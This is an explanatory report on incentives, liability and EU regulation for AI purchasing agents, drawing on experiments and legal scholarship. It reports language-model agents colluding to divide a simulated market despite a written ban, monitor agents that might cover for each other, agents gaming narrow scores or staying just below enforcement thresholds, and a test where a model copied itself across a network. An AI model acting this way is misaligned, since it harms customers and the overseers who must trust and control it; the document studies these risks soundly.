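Monitoring and liability support each other. Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed to deter cheating, and a penalty that someone can collect makes each inspection more useful. If either the chance of detection or the collectible penalty is zero, the supplier loses nothing by cheating.

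Inspectors make mistakes, which weakens the case for inspecting rarely and punishing severely to save money. If *r* is the chance that an inspection wrongly condemns an honest delivery, even an honest supplier expects to lose *r* × *F*. Only the additional risk from cheating deters it, so the condition becomes (*q* − *r*) × *F* ≥ *g*.

| Cheats detected | Honest deliveries condemned | Penalty needed | Expected cost to an honest supplier per order |
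|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | $40,000 | None |
| 5% | 1% | $50,000 | $500 |
| 10% | None | $20,000 | None |
| 10% | 1% | About $22,200 | About $222 |

The second row's terms would lead an honest supplier that earns $300 on an order to stop selling to the pump maker. Better evidence deters dishonest suppliers and also protects honest ones.

The pump maker can set its detection rate by choosing how many deliveries to test. If a $60 laboratory test reveals 80 percent of substitutions, testing about 6 deliveries in 100 detects 5 percent of them, and testing 12 or 13 detects 10 percent. The extra tests cost about $375 per hundred deliveries and make up for the $20,000 that the supplier couldn't pay.

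The earlier calculation for the purchasing manager's reviews counted only the errors she caught. Inspections can be worthwhile even if they catch nothing, provided suppliers know about them and behave better as a result. But random inspections can't deter unintentional mistakes, such as misreading a database.

Good records also help a buyer that catches one violation find others. If a supplier cheats on 20 orders and the pump maker has a 5 percent chance of detecting each one, it has a 64 percent chance of detecting at least one. If the first discovery leads it to test samples from all 20, the chance of punishment for any one order rises from 5 to 64 percent, so a penalty of about $3,100 per order is enough to deter cheating. But the total penalty would be about $62,000, so a supplier with only $20,000 could not pay it in full and would still gain from cheating.

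### Choosing what to measure

In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmström (1979) derived the condition under which adding imperfect information improves a contract based on results alone. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* states the resulting rule that a contract should include every signal that is informative about the agent's effort. The signal must add information beyond what the result provides.

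If the pump maker's bearings become 10 percent more expensive, a human buyer may have been careless or the price of steel may have risen. The steel price helps to show which happened, so the buyer's bonus should depend on what he paid for bearings relative to the price of steel. For the same reason, the firm's contract with its AI agent's vendor should use the steel price and the log entry showing whether the agent checked open orders. It should give little weight to total spending, which mostly depends on how many pumps the firm sells.

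Principal-agent theory fits software less well than it fits a human buyer. Holmström assumed that the agent dislikes effort and risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an agent that is indifferent to risk, since a contract can then solve the problem through how it divides the risk. An AI purchasing agent has no money to cover a loss, but its vendor does. If the vendor refunded every duplicate order, the company using the agent wouldn't need to know how carefully the vendor's engineers worked.

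The refund would create a new moral hazard by giving the pump maker less reason to repair its database. The vendor would want to exclude duplicates caused by the customer's own data, so both firms would need the log to settle who was at fault. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb add that the gain from more precise measures can shrink towards zero as the agency problem weakens. For an agent that doesn't shirk, precise records may be most useful for finding faults rather than setting pay.

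Strong rewards for the measured part of a job can also draw effort away from the parts that nobody measures, as Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. If the pump maker scored its agent only on price, the agent might save $200 on an order by choosing a less punctual supplier. If that choice raised the chance of a $3,000 delay by 10 percentage points, it would cost the firm an average of $300 in delays.

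People have limited effort, so the more they put into one task, the less they have for others. An AI agent that buys bearings may have plenty of computing power and still neglect on-time delivery because its score doesn't include delivery times. Adding them would help, but the agent might then choose bearings that arrive on time and wear out early.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from models of pay for performance to a broader view in which employees have several tasks and firms rely heavily on non-financial instruments. For software, these instruments probably matter more than any reward. For example, a pump maker that uses an AI agent to buy bearings can limit it to suppliers whose bearings have passed a durability test, and ask someone else to judge quality.

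Companies could also have agents watch each other. Kolt quotes the economist Hal Varian's observation that principals commonly use such arrangements, as when the authorities reward citizens for reporting crimes. The pump maker could score a second agent on the faults it finds in the first agent's orders. If the second agent gains a point for every alert, it will flag everything. If it gains 10 points for a correct alert and loses 1 for a false one, it does best to flag any order with more than about a 9 percent chance of being wrong.

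Kolt calls using one AI agent to monitor another promising but potentially perilous, partly because people may trust the pair too much. Two agents with the same goal might also cover for each other. The warehouse's receiving agent is a better monitor for some faults because it is scored on accurate stock counts, so it has no reason to confirm a delivery of bearings that never arrived.

### Reputation, bonds and other safeguards

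| Safeguard | Who pays | What triggers the consequence | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The offender, in lost sales | Bad reviews or a recorded breach | New identities, false reviews, purchased accounts |
| Bond | The seller, which deposits money in advance | A proven breach | False claims by buyers |
| Escrow | The buyer pays early; the seller waits for the money | Failed delivery or inspection | Defects that appear after inspection |
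| Mediation of disputes | The parties, who share the fee | A complaint | Pressure from whichever party brings more cases |
| Certification | Usually the seller or developer | A failed audit | A lenient certifier; changes after the audit |
| Insurance | The policyholder, through premiums | A covered loss | Carelessness after buying cover; hidden risks |

A supplier caught cheating loses the future earnings its good reputation would have brought. If it earns $300 per order and expects 20 more orders from the pump maker, it could lose $6,000. With a 5 percent chance of detection, cheating costs it $300 on average, far less than the $2,000 gain. If ten such buyers share their records and would all leave once it is caught, it could lose $60,000, and cheating costs it $3,000 on average. Reputation therefore protects a small buyer mainly when buyers share what they know.

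New identities can remove the protection that reputation provides. If opening another account costs $500, including sales lost while the account is new, a cheat loses at most $500, however valuable its old reputation was. False reviews can also be cheap. If each invented order costs $15 in fees, 20 reviews cost $300. A marketplace can resist both tactics by linking accounts to verified owners and counting only reviews backed by real payments, but colluding firms can still build a record by trading with one another.

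Hadfield and Koh ask how long a record should last. An agent that breached one contract by accident may not deserve a permanent ban, and very long records can lead buyers to herd towards a few established agents. They cite a model in which participants can manipulate their records and cooperation among long-lived players always breaks down. They also note that agents might trade their records in a market. A fraudster could then buy a history of 1,000 honest orders, and even an honest owner could keep such a history after replacing the model that earned it.

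A bond is harder to escape because the seller pays before it trades. A $20,000 deposit lets the pump maker collect the penalty in the first example, provided it detects 10 percent of cheats. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the deposit costs the supplier $1,600 a year, which matters more to a small firm than to a large one. Escrow ties up less money. A third party holds the $4,600 until the bearings arrive and pass inspection, then pays the supplier. This protects the buyer against non-delivery, but not against bearings that fail six months later.

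Both mechanisms need someone to decide whether the goods were faulty. A mediator has an incentive to keep a large supplier happy if they hear 500 of its disputes each year and only one of the pump maker's. Fixed fees and random assignment of cases would reduce that incentive.

Certification has the weaknesses described earlier, including certifiers' dependence on the companies they judge. Hadfield and Koh suggest a stricter version, modelled on occupational licences, that would require special training for agents in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure. Losing a licence would exclude an agent from the whole field, a much larger penalty than losing one customer. Licensing would also give licensed developers an interest in keeping the requirements high enough to shut out rivals.

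Insurance pays the victim even if the offender has no money, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose monitoring would reduce the pump maker's expected losses from $10,000 to $4,000 a year. A fully insured firm gains nothing from monitoring if its premium stays the same. If the insurer can inspect the logs and lowers the premium by $6,000, the firm will pay $3,000 for a monitor. A deductible, the part of each loss that the firm bears, gives it some reason to be careful even when the insurer can't see what it does.

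Agents built on the same model create a harder problem for insurers. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent annual chance of a $50,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will almost never see more than twenty. If the losses would all come from one shared flaw, the insurer instead has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $50 million. The average cost is the same, but a small insurer could not survive a $50 million payout, so it has good reason to cap its cover or exclude such losses. Before relying on its policy, the pump maker should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers an order that its agent had permission to place but should not have placed.

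### What makes agents cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these ideas in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's version, two cooperating agents earn 2 points each and two selfish agents earn 1 each. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 3.

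Researchers told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points. The researchers then changed the rules so that cooperating could earn a model more points.

- Under repetition, the same agents met again with a probability of 80 percent after each round. A selfish move gains 1 point at once but can cost 1 point in each later round, of which there are four on average.
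- Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent moves. In one version they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Under mediation, agents could let a neutral program play for them. It could cooperate if both agents delegated to it, and otherwise play selfishly for the one that had. This is different from mediating a dispute, since the program acts before anything goes wrong.
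- Under contracts, agents agreed on payments that depended on their moves. If a selfish player has to pay a cooperating one 2 points, it keeps only 1 of its 3, and cooperation is the better choice whatever the other does.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table gives average scores across the four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone acted selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulated population in which users gradually switched to models that earned more.

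| Rules | All six models equally common | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can each sustain cooperation among rational players, though the mechanisms that rely on repeated play need enough future rounds. It is also stable for everyone to play selfishly, so the proof doesn't predict which outcome will occur. The large differences in the table came from how the models responded to the rules.

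Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, which is discouraging for online marketplaces that rely on reputation. More information also made matters worse, perhaps because the models handled long histories badly. A marketplace shouldn't assume that buyers' agents will reward honest sellers just because it displays their ratings. It should test whether they do and, if necessary, penalize bad sellers itself, for instance by lowering their limits.

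Contracts produced the highest average score, but the gains were uneven. When all six models were equally common, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored if every model had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. A contract can prevent cheating and still leave one side with most of the benefit, as in Anthropic's internal market, where the stronger model got better prices.

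### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* tested whether public rules with automatic penalties could stop collusion. Two agents ran firms that made the same two products in a Cournot market, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In an earlier study that the experiment copied, language models divided such a market so that each firm made almost only one product. If the products were small and large bearings, a pump maker would have only one real source for each size.

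The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, their instructions also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored production figures for signs of market division and applied a published schedule of penalties. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200, and ended with suspension. Firms that competed again could earn credits that reduced later penalties.

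| Measure | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. *Institutional AI* explains this using the deterrence condition given earlier, where *g* is the extra profit from collusion and *F* is the expected fines and suspensions. Fines could deter the agents whether or not they cared about money for its own sake, because their instructions were to maximise profit and the fines reduced it.

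The threat of sanctions alone rarely deterred the agents. The program imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. This is compatible with the formula. If collusion raises a firm's profit from $1,000 to $1,250 a round, a 35 percent fine takes about $438, so the chance of a fine must be at least 57 percent to offset the $250 gain. With a 100 percent fine, a 20 percent chance is enough. Agents may have had to learn from the first fines that more would follow.

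The improvement is hard to interpret. The program based its fines partly on how concentrated each product's market was and how far each firm specialised, and the researchers calculated the collusion level from the same two measures. So agents could have learned to produce a little of both goods without competing much harder. Profits fell by 16 percent, but the fines themselves may account for some of that, and the main results don't include the prices customers paid. The enforced rules also came with notices that explained what the program watched for and how to recover, so the comparison with the written ban doesn't isolate the effect of fines.

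Simulations like these can refute a general claim. Regulators should no longer accept "we told the agent not to collude" as sufficient, because that instruction failed even in a simple market with nothing to distract the agents. Simulations can also show that a mechanism that seems sound in theory, such as reputation, may fail with particular models.

Both experiments are much weaker evidence of how far the same rules would reduce collusion among real firms, because enforcement was immediate and free, nobody appealed, and no firm could move its business elsewhere. *Institutional AI* had only two firms, and it lists as a limitation that agents could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. A real supplier could hire lawyers, choose a model that triggers fewer alerts, or lobby for a higher threshold. The sensible next step would be a trial in one marketplace, with modest fines and an appeals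 process, that measures the prices customers pay as its main outcome.

### When loyal agents harm the public

All these incentives could work perfectly and still leave the public worse off. Suppose 100 pump makers hear a rumour of a bearing shortage. Each normally orders 400 bearings, but each agent now orders 800 to protect its principal. Total orders rise from 40,000 to 80,000, the price rises sharply, and a hospital waits for a pump because another firm has stockpiled the bearings needed to make it. No agent lied, colluded or exceeded its mandate, so the deterrence formula does not apply.

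Kolt objects to the usual aim of building an agent that reliably serves one person. His example is an agent that runs an online shop profitably by discriminating unfairly between customers or buying goods that badly damage the environment. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar danger in bargaining. Each side may gain by choosing a tougher agent than the other's, until the agents are so tough that profitable deals collapse.

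Firms hoarded goods and polluted rivers long before they had AI agents, and existing taxes and regulations largely deal with such harms. This suggests that not every harm involving an agent needs its own rule. But agents can make old problems larger. Kolt cites a point from agency law that delegation lets a business expand and that an agent may do things the owner would not. For example, a purchasing manager might hesitate to buy the last bearings from a hospital's supplier, but her AI agent may have no information about the hospital.

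Kolt would instead have developers build agents that take a wider range of interests into account. This could prevent some obvious harms, although people will disagree about whose interests count and how much. Competition would also discourage developers from building such agents. When Tewolde and colleagues let users switch models without changing the rules of the games, the more cooperative models fell out of use and everybody earned less. A pump maker whose agent left bearings for others would be at a disadvantage, and its director might soon buy an agent that gave less weight to others' interests.

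The remaining reply is to change the rules so that agents also benefit from considerate conduct. In the same experiments, cooperation spread once contracts or mediators rewarded it. But cooperation between firms may harm their customers. Four bearing makers could use an enforceable contract to keep prices high as easily as to share honest delivery forecasts. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion, and Hadfield and Koh add that a company selling agents to all four might profit from designing them to sustain high prices. Someone representing the people outside the contract therefore has to be able to reject it.

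In the bearing shortage, the supplier could ration its stock by each customer's purchases over the previous year. A firm would then gain nothing by doubling its order, so even a completely selfish agent would have no reason to do it. A pump maker that opened last month would get almost no bearings under that rule, so the supplier would need to reserve a share for it.

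## What the law requires and who answers for an agent

Suppose the pump maker's agent orders the same 400 bearings twice by mistake, and the supplier ships both lots. Returning the second lot costs $840, made up of a 15 percent restocking fee ($690) and return freight ($150). Most of the law that determines who pays is much older than AI agents. Its details differ between countries, and few courts have yet applied it to AI agents.

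### Does the order bind the firm?

Agency law governs people who act for others. Kolt quotes the standard American summary, under which agency arises when one person agrees to have another act for them and under their control, and the other consents. Software isn't a legal person and can't consent, so the purchasing agent isn't an agent under this definition. A court could instead treat it as a tool through which the firm itself places orders.

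The comparison with a human buyer still helps show how far a firm's responsibility extends. The firm is normally responsible for acts within the buyer's actual authority, meaning what the firm allowed. It is also responsible for acts within the buyer's apparent authority, meaning what the firm's own conduct led the other party to believe it allowed.

| Order | Does it bind the pump maker? | Evidence that decides |
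|---|---|---|
| The $4,600 duplicate, within every limit | Probably. A buyer's own mistake rarely undoes a contract unless the seller knew or should have known of it | The mandate, and anything showing that the supplier noticed the duplicate |
| An $8,000 order, above the agent's $5,000 limit, from a supplier that never saw the limit | Probably, if the firm has paid for similar orders before | Past orders and payments |
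| The same order from a supplier that had a copy of the mandate | Probably not, unless the firm keeps the goods | The supplier's copy of the mandate, with its date |
| An order that the supplier caused by hiding an instruction in its quote | Probably not | The quote exactly as it arrived |
| An order by a thief with a stolen credential | Probably not, unless the firm's conduct misled the supplier | Login records, and when the firm reported the theft |

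As the second and third rows show, hiding the $5,000 limit helps the firm bargain but gives it little protection in court. One solution is a credential that confirms an order is authorised without revealing the limit. The firm could also agree with its regular suppliers that either side may cancel a duplicate within 24 hours.

A company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal handles small claims and based its decision on careless misinformation rather than contract law, so the case doesn't settle whether a purchase an agent makes by mistake is binding.

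*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company that sold the software, so the vendor of a purchasing agent might face a similar argument.

### Who pays for the loss

The pump maker would first look at its contract with the agent's vendor. The firm can probably recover the $840 if the vendor promised that the agent checks open orders, but probably not if the vendor promised only access to the software and excluded other liability.

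If no contract term helps the firm, it could claim that the vendor was negligent, meaning the vendor failed to take reasonable care. Many courts restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. Negligence matters more when someone gets hurt, for example if the agent tells the warehouse to put both lots on a shelf built for one and the shelf collapses on a haulier's driver.

The driver has no contract with anyone involved, so he has to show that somebody was careless and that harm was foreseeable. Hadfield and Koh argue that this is a problem because agents are unpredictable and few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control. Blycha and colleagues reply that courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Developers have published reports of incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, so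 a firm that deploys one should expect some such mistakes. That reply is convincing for an overloaded shelf, but less so for harm unlike anything in the published reports.

Blycha and colleagues explain a perverse incentive that Kolt identified in agency law. A principal's liability for its agent's wrongs depends partly on how much it controls the agent, so a firm could try to escape liability by exercising less control. Negligence law partly corrects this, because failing to set limits can itself be careless. Kolt would divide liability among those who design, deploy and use an agent according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. These may be different parties, since the pump maker knew the shelf's weight limit but the agent's developer may have far more money.

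A detailed mandate won't protect the pump maker against a claim by the driver. Blycha and colleagues, who otherwise put great weight on recorded mandates, accept that a document the defendant wrote doesn't determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The mandate mainly helps in disputes with parties that have dealt with the firm.

The standard of care can also rise as better tools become available. Blycha and colleagues note that Australian authorities took enforcement action against the bank Westpac because it lacked adequate automated monitoring of transactions. By the same reasoning, a court might find it careless to run a purchasing agent without a duplicate-order check that costs almost nothing.

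Product liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as physical goods. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for injury and damage to private property, so it could help the driver but not a firm seeking a restocking fee.

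If a pump maker's AI agent buys substandard bearings and a pump fails and injures someone, the injured person can sue the firm as the manufacturer of a defective pump. They could do the same if a human had chosen the bearings.

The EU had planned a separate directive on AI liability but formally withdrew it in October 2025. Negligence claims therefore still depend on 27 national legal systems. A study for the European Parliament has recommended a single regulation that would impose strict liability for high-risk AI.

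### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents qualify as AI systems under the Act, but that most of the Act's duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk. The classification depends on what a system is for rather than how it works. A system can be high-risk because it is a product or safety component that already needs outside certification, such as a medical device, or because it is meant for a listed use, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or critical infrastructure.

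An agent that buys bearings falls into neither group. If the pump maker also used it to screen job applicants, the agent would become high-risk. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the developer's legal duties as its "provider", the Act's term for whoever puts a system on the market under its own name.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Which agents | Applies from |
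|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | High-risk only | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it | High-risk only | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep its logs, tell workers about it | High-risk only | The same dates |
| 50 | Provider, and deployers for deepfakes | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark synthetic content | Any risk level | 2 August 2026, with a grace period for some marking |

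In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to delaying the Act's high-risk rules, so a firm that starts using a hiring agent this year has more than a year before these articles apply to it.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) doubt that current tools can satisfy Article 12. Popular software for building agents can record each step, but Nannini and colleagues think an adequate log must also show why an agent abandoned one plan for another. That is a demanding interpretation, since the article refers to recording events. They also warn that recording everything could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which limits how much personal data a firm may collect.

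Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is long enough for investigating most security breaches, but too short for investigating hiring bias that takes years to appear.

The same article requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This requirement doesn't apply to the purchasing manager's agent, which isn't high-risk, even though its log reveals a great deal about her. If the firm used AI software to rate her performance from that log, the software would probably be high-risk under the employment category. The GDPR protects her in either case.

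Article 50 is the provision most likely to affect ordinary agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that transparency must extend to everyone whose interests an agent affects, including people who receive its emails. A supplier's employee who exchanges messages with the agent fits the article well. A driver whose shifts change because of the agent's orders fits much less well, since he never interacts with it. Many bystanders may therefore have no right under Article 50 to learn that an agent was involved.

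### When no person sees an agent's output

Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk system should be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, and override or reverse them. This requirement works for a program that gives a recruiter one score for one applicant, but Nannini and colleagues find it much harder to apply when one agent delegates work to others.

Suppose 300 people apply for a job. One agent extracts their work histories, a second scores them, a third ranks them and a fourth rejects 295 by email. The agents produce almost 900 outputs, but the recruiter sees only five names. If the first agent mistakes a year of parental leave for unemployment, the second gives the applicant a low score, and the later agents rely on that score. The recruiter can reject any of the five finalists, but she can't reverse a mistaken rejection because she doesn't see the rejected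 applicants.

Article 14 doesn't require the human overseer to approve every output. Oversight has to be proportionate to the risk, so providers can sometimes rely on checks after the event. But according to Nannini and colleagues, nobody has a validated way to tell whether oversight remains adequate across a whole chain. Draft international guidance doesn't help, because it is written for a single system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. The researchers leave open whether regulators can interpret Article 14 to allow audits and general supervision of such chains, or whether lawmakers will have to amend it.

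For the hiring chain, the provider could hold the rejection emails for a day and show the recruiter a random sample of rejected applicants with their original CVs. Nannini and colleagues also suggest pausing only the work that depends on a disputed step. If the recruiter questions one work history, the agents could keep scoring the other 299 applicants but would have to wait to rank them. These measures would give her real power to correct errors, but the provider would still have to find out how many errors she catches.

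Testing the chain before sale is difficult too. An agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can follow up to *k*ⁿ paths, so ten tools and six steps allow a million. Some agents also find new tools after deployment. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems are supposed to have written agreements with their suppliers, which is impossible if nobody knows in advance which tools the agent will choose.

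An agent's behaviour may also drift as it accumulates memories, even without an update. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if nobody can trace its drift. Regulators haven't confirmed this interpretation, but before using an agent to hire people, a buyer should ask how the vendor detects such changes.

### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

A firm that uses agents can easily confuse its own duties with those of the company that built the underlying model, or with voluntary guidance.

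| Rule | Binding? | Mainly addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Yes, from the dates above | Providers and deployers |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Developers of the underlying models |
| EU code of practice for those models | No, but following it helps to show compliance | The same developers |
| GDPR | Yes | Any firm whose agents handle personal data |
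| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Organisations that deploy agents |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | Developers and users of agents |
| US federal practices for incidents in training and testing | No | AI laboratories |

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's AI Office has said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can also determine whether it poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them against attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a pump maker that adapts such a model to its own purchasing becomes its developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

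Older laws may impose more urgent duties on a firm than the AI Act does. If a hospital's agent exposes patient data, the hospital may have to warn cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours and the data protection authority within 72 hours. These deadlines apply whether an agent or an employee caused the leak.

Nannini and colleagues describe Singapore's framework as the first national one specifically for agentic AI. Organisations that follow it limit an agent's risks in advance, build safeguards into its design and keep people meaningfully accountable. The pump maker would probably find the framework more useful than the AI Act's high-risk rules, which don't cover its purchasing. NIST's initiative, launched in February 2026, focuses on technical standards in areas such as identity and security.

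Neither Singapore nor NIST can fine a firm for ignoring this advice. The advice could still matter in a negligence case, because a judge deciding what a careful firm would have done may well consult published guidance.

### Registering agents

Hadfield and Koh suggest that an agent could have to be registered to an identified person or company before it can make contracts, and that this owner would then answer for everything it did. A supplier dealing with the agent would always know whom to sue. But this would hold owners responsible for more than most current law does, and users increasingly give agents broad goals. Someone who tells an agent to earn $1 million may have little idea how it will do so.

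The legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes a tiered registration system for agents, which Blycha and colleagues summarise. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier. Standard registration also records the agent's purpose, its responsible deployer, the data it can access and its degree of autonomy, and gives the deployer legal protections in return. Full registration adds a bond and a procedure for resolving disputes. The tiers would spare small projects some paperwork, but to succeed, the system would have to protect deployers enough that they have a reason to register without leaving victims uncompensated.

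The EU already has a narrow register of AI systems. Providers must enter systems for the listed high-risk uses in a public database before selling them. They must also register systems that fall under a listed use but that they have judged not to be high-risk. The database identifies each system and its provider but doesn't record what an agent may do or has done.

Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would go further. An agent's entry would link to machine-readable legal terms, and each party's software would check those terms before a transaction and refuse anything outside them. This check could have stopped an $8,000 order from an agent with a $5,000 limit, but it would have let the duplicate through because the terms allowed it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the economic effect of such a registry.

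All these proposals must define what counts as one agent. A registry that required a separate entry for each short-lived sub-agent would collect millions of records that nobody reads. It seems more practical to register the firm's deployment and use the firm's log to identify the copy that acted.

### Would legal personhood close a gap?

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, as companies do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers can separate these rights and duties and give an agent only those that solve a particular problem. They might let an agent make contracts and make it subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. Most of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI agents.

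The main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later, the agent causes harm, and the victim finds nobody to sue. Maritime law has faced a similar problem because shipowners can be far away or hidden behind shell companies. A claimant can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would be enough. A sponsor can die, hide their identity, or argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Making the agent liable would give the victim a defendant in each case.

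The main objection is that owners could use personhood to avoid responsibility. Leibo and colleagues propose a modern version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to trade with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. If the pump maker's agent has a $10,000 fund and causes $60,000 of damage, such a cap leaves the victim $50,000 short, although the firm might otherwise have had to pay in full. The firm would also have a reason to assign its riskiest work to the agent with the smallest fund.

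Supporters could answer that an owner can already limit its losses by putting an agent in a separate company, and that compulsory capital or insurance would at least guarantee victims some compensation. That is a good argument for requiring a fund, but it doesn't justify capping the owner's liability, because the law could let victims claim from the fund first and then from the owner.

The objection is weaker for an agent with no owner, since there is nobody to protect. But the comparison with ships is limited, because a ship is valuable and exists in one place, whereas seizing one copy of a program doesn't stop another. Leibo and colleagues recognise that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials. They suggest a court could instead revoke the agent's registration, after which others would refuse to deal with it.

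This depends on cooperation from banks, hosting companies and registries. Courts can already order many of them to freeze an account or stop a service. Personhood might let a victim start a case without first finding an owner, but it would add little to a court's power to stop the agent. It would therefore be useful only in the narrow set of cases where the victim can't find an owner, and the pump maker's agent isn't one of them.

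### What authorities can enforce

Nannini and colleagues found no enforcement actions under the AI Act by April 2026. Some of its prohibitions were already enforceable by then, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and all 27 EU countries had designated authorities. Finland became the first with a fully operational system in January 2026.

The authorities also lacked detailed guidance. The Commission missed a February 2026 deadline to explain which systems are high-risk, and the AI Office described its views on agents as "only preliminary". A regulator that fined a firm for failing to oversee a chain of agents would have to defend its own interpretation of Article 14 in court.

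Gardhouse and colleagues note that enforcement is split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that agents make it harder to decide which should act. Suppose a German employer uses a hiring agent that an Irish company built on an American model. If the agent rejects too many older applicants, the fault could lie in the model, the Irish company's instructions or the employer's settings. Investigators need technical staff who can test all three, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to provide this expertise.

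Even skilled investigators can only examine logs that someone has kept. Nannini and colleagues point out that companies whose tools an agent uses fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories. For example, an external database might hold the only record of what an agent retrieved, but the Act only encourages the database's operator to cooperate.

The Act applies to foreign companies if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people use the systems' outputs there. Regulators therefore have real power over a large developer with European customers and revenue, but much less over a fraudster abroad, from whom they may have no practical way to collect fines.

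Authorities can also use general law against developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state claims that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading statements about safety. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. The case could show how far existing law reaches, but only where authorities can identify the developer.

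Agents run privately from openly available models are the hardest to reach, because no host keeps their logs or can shut them down. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic in which such a model copied itself to all eight computers in a small network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen on a protected network. If an agent spread this way, authorities would have to work through the companies it depends on. A bank could freeze its money and a cloud provider could close its account, but neither could remove it from a computer whose owner doesn't know it is there.
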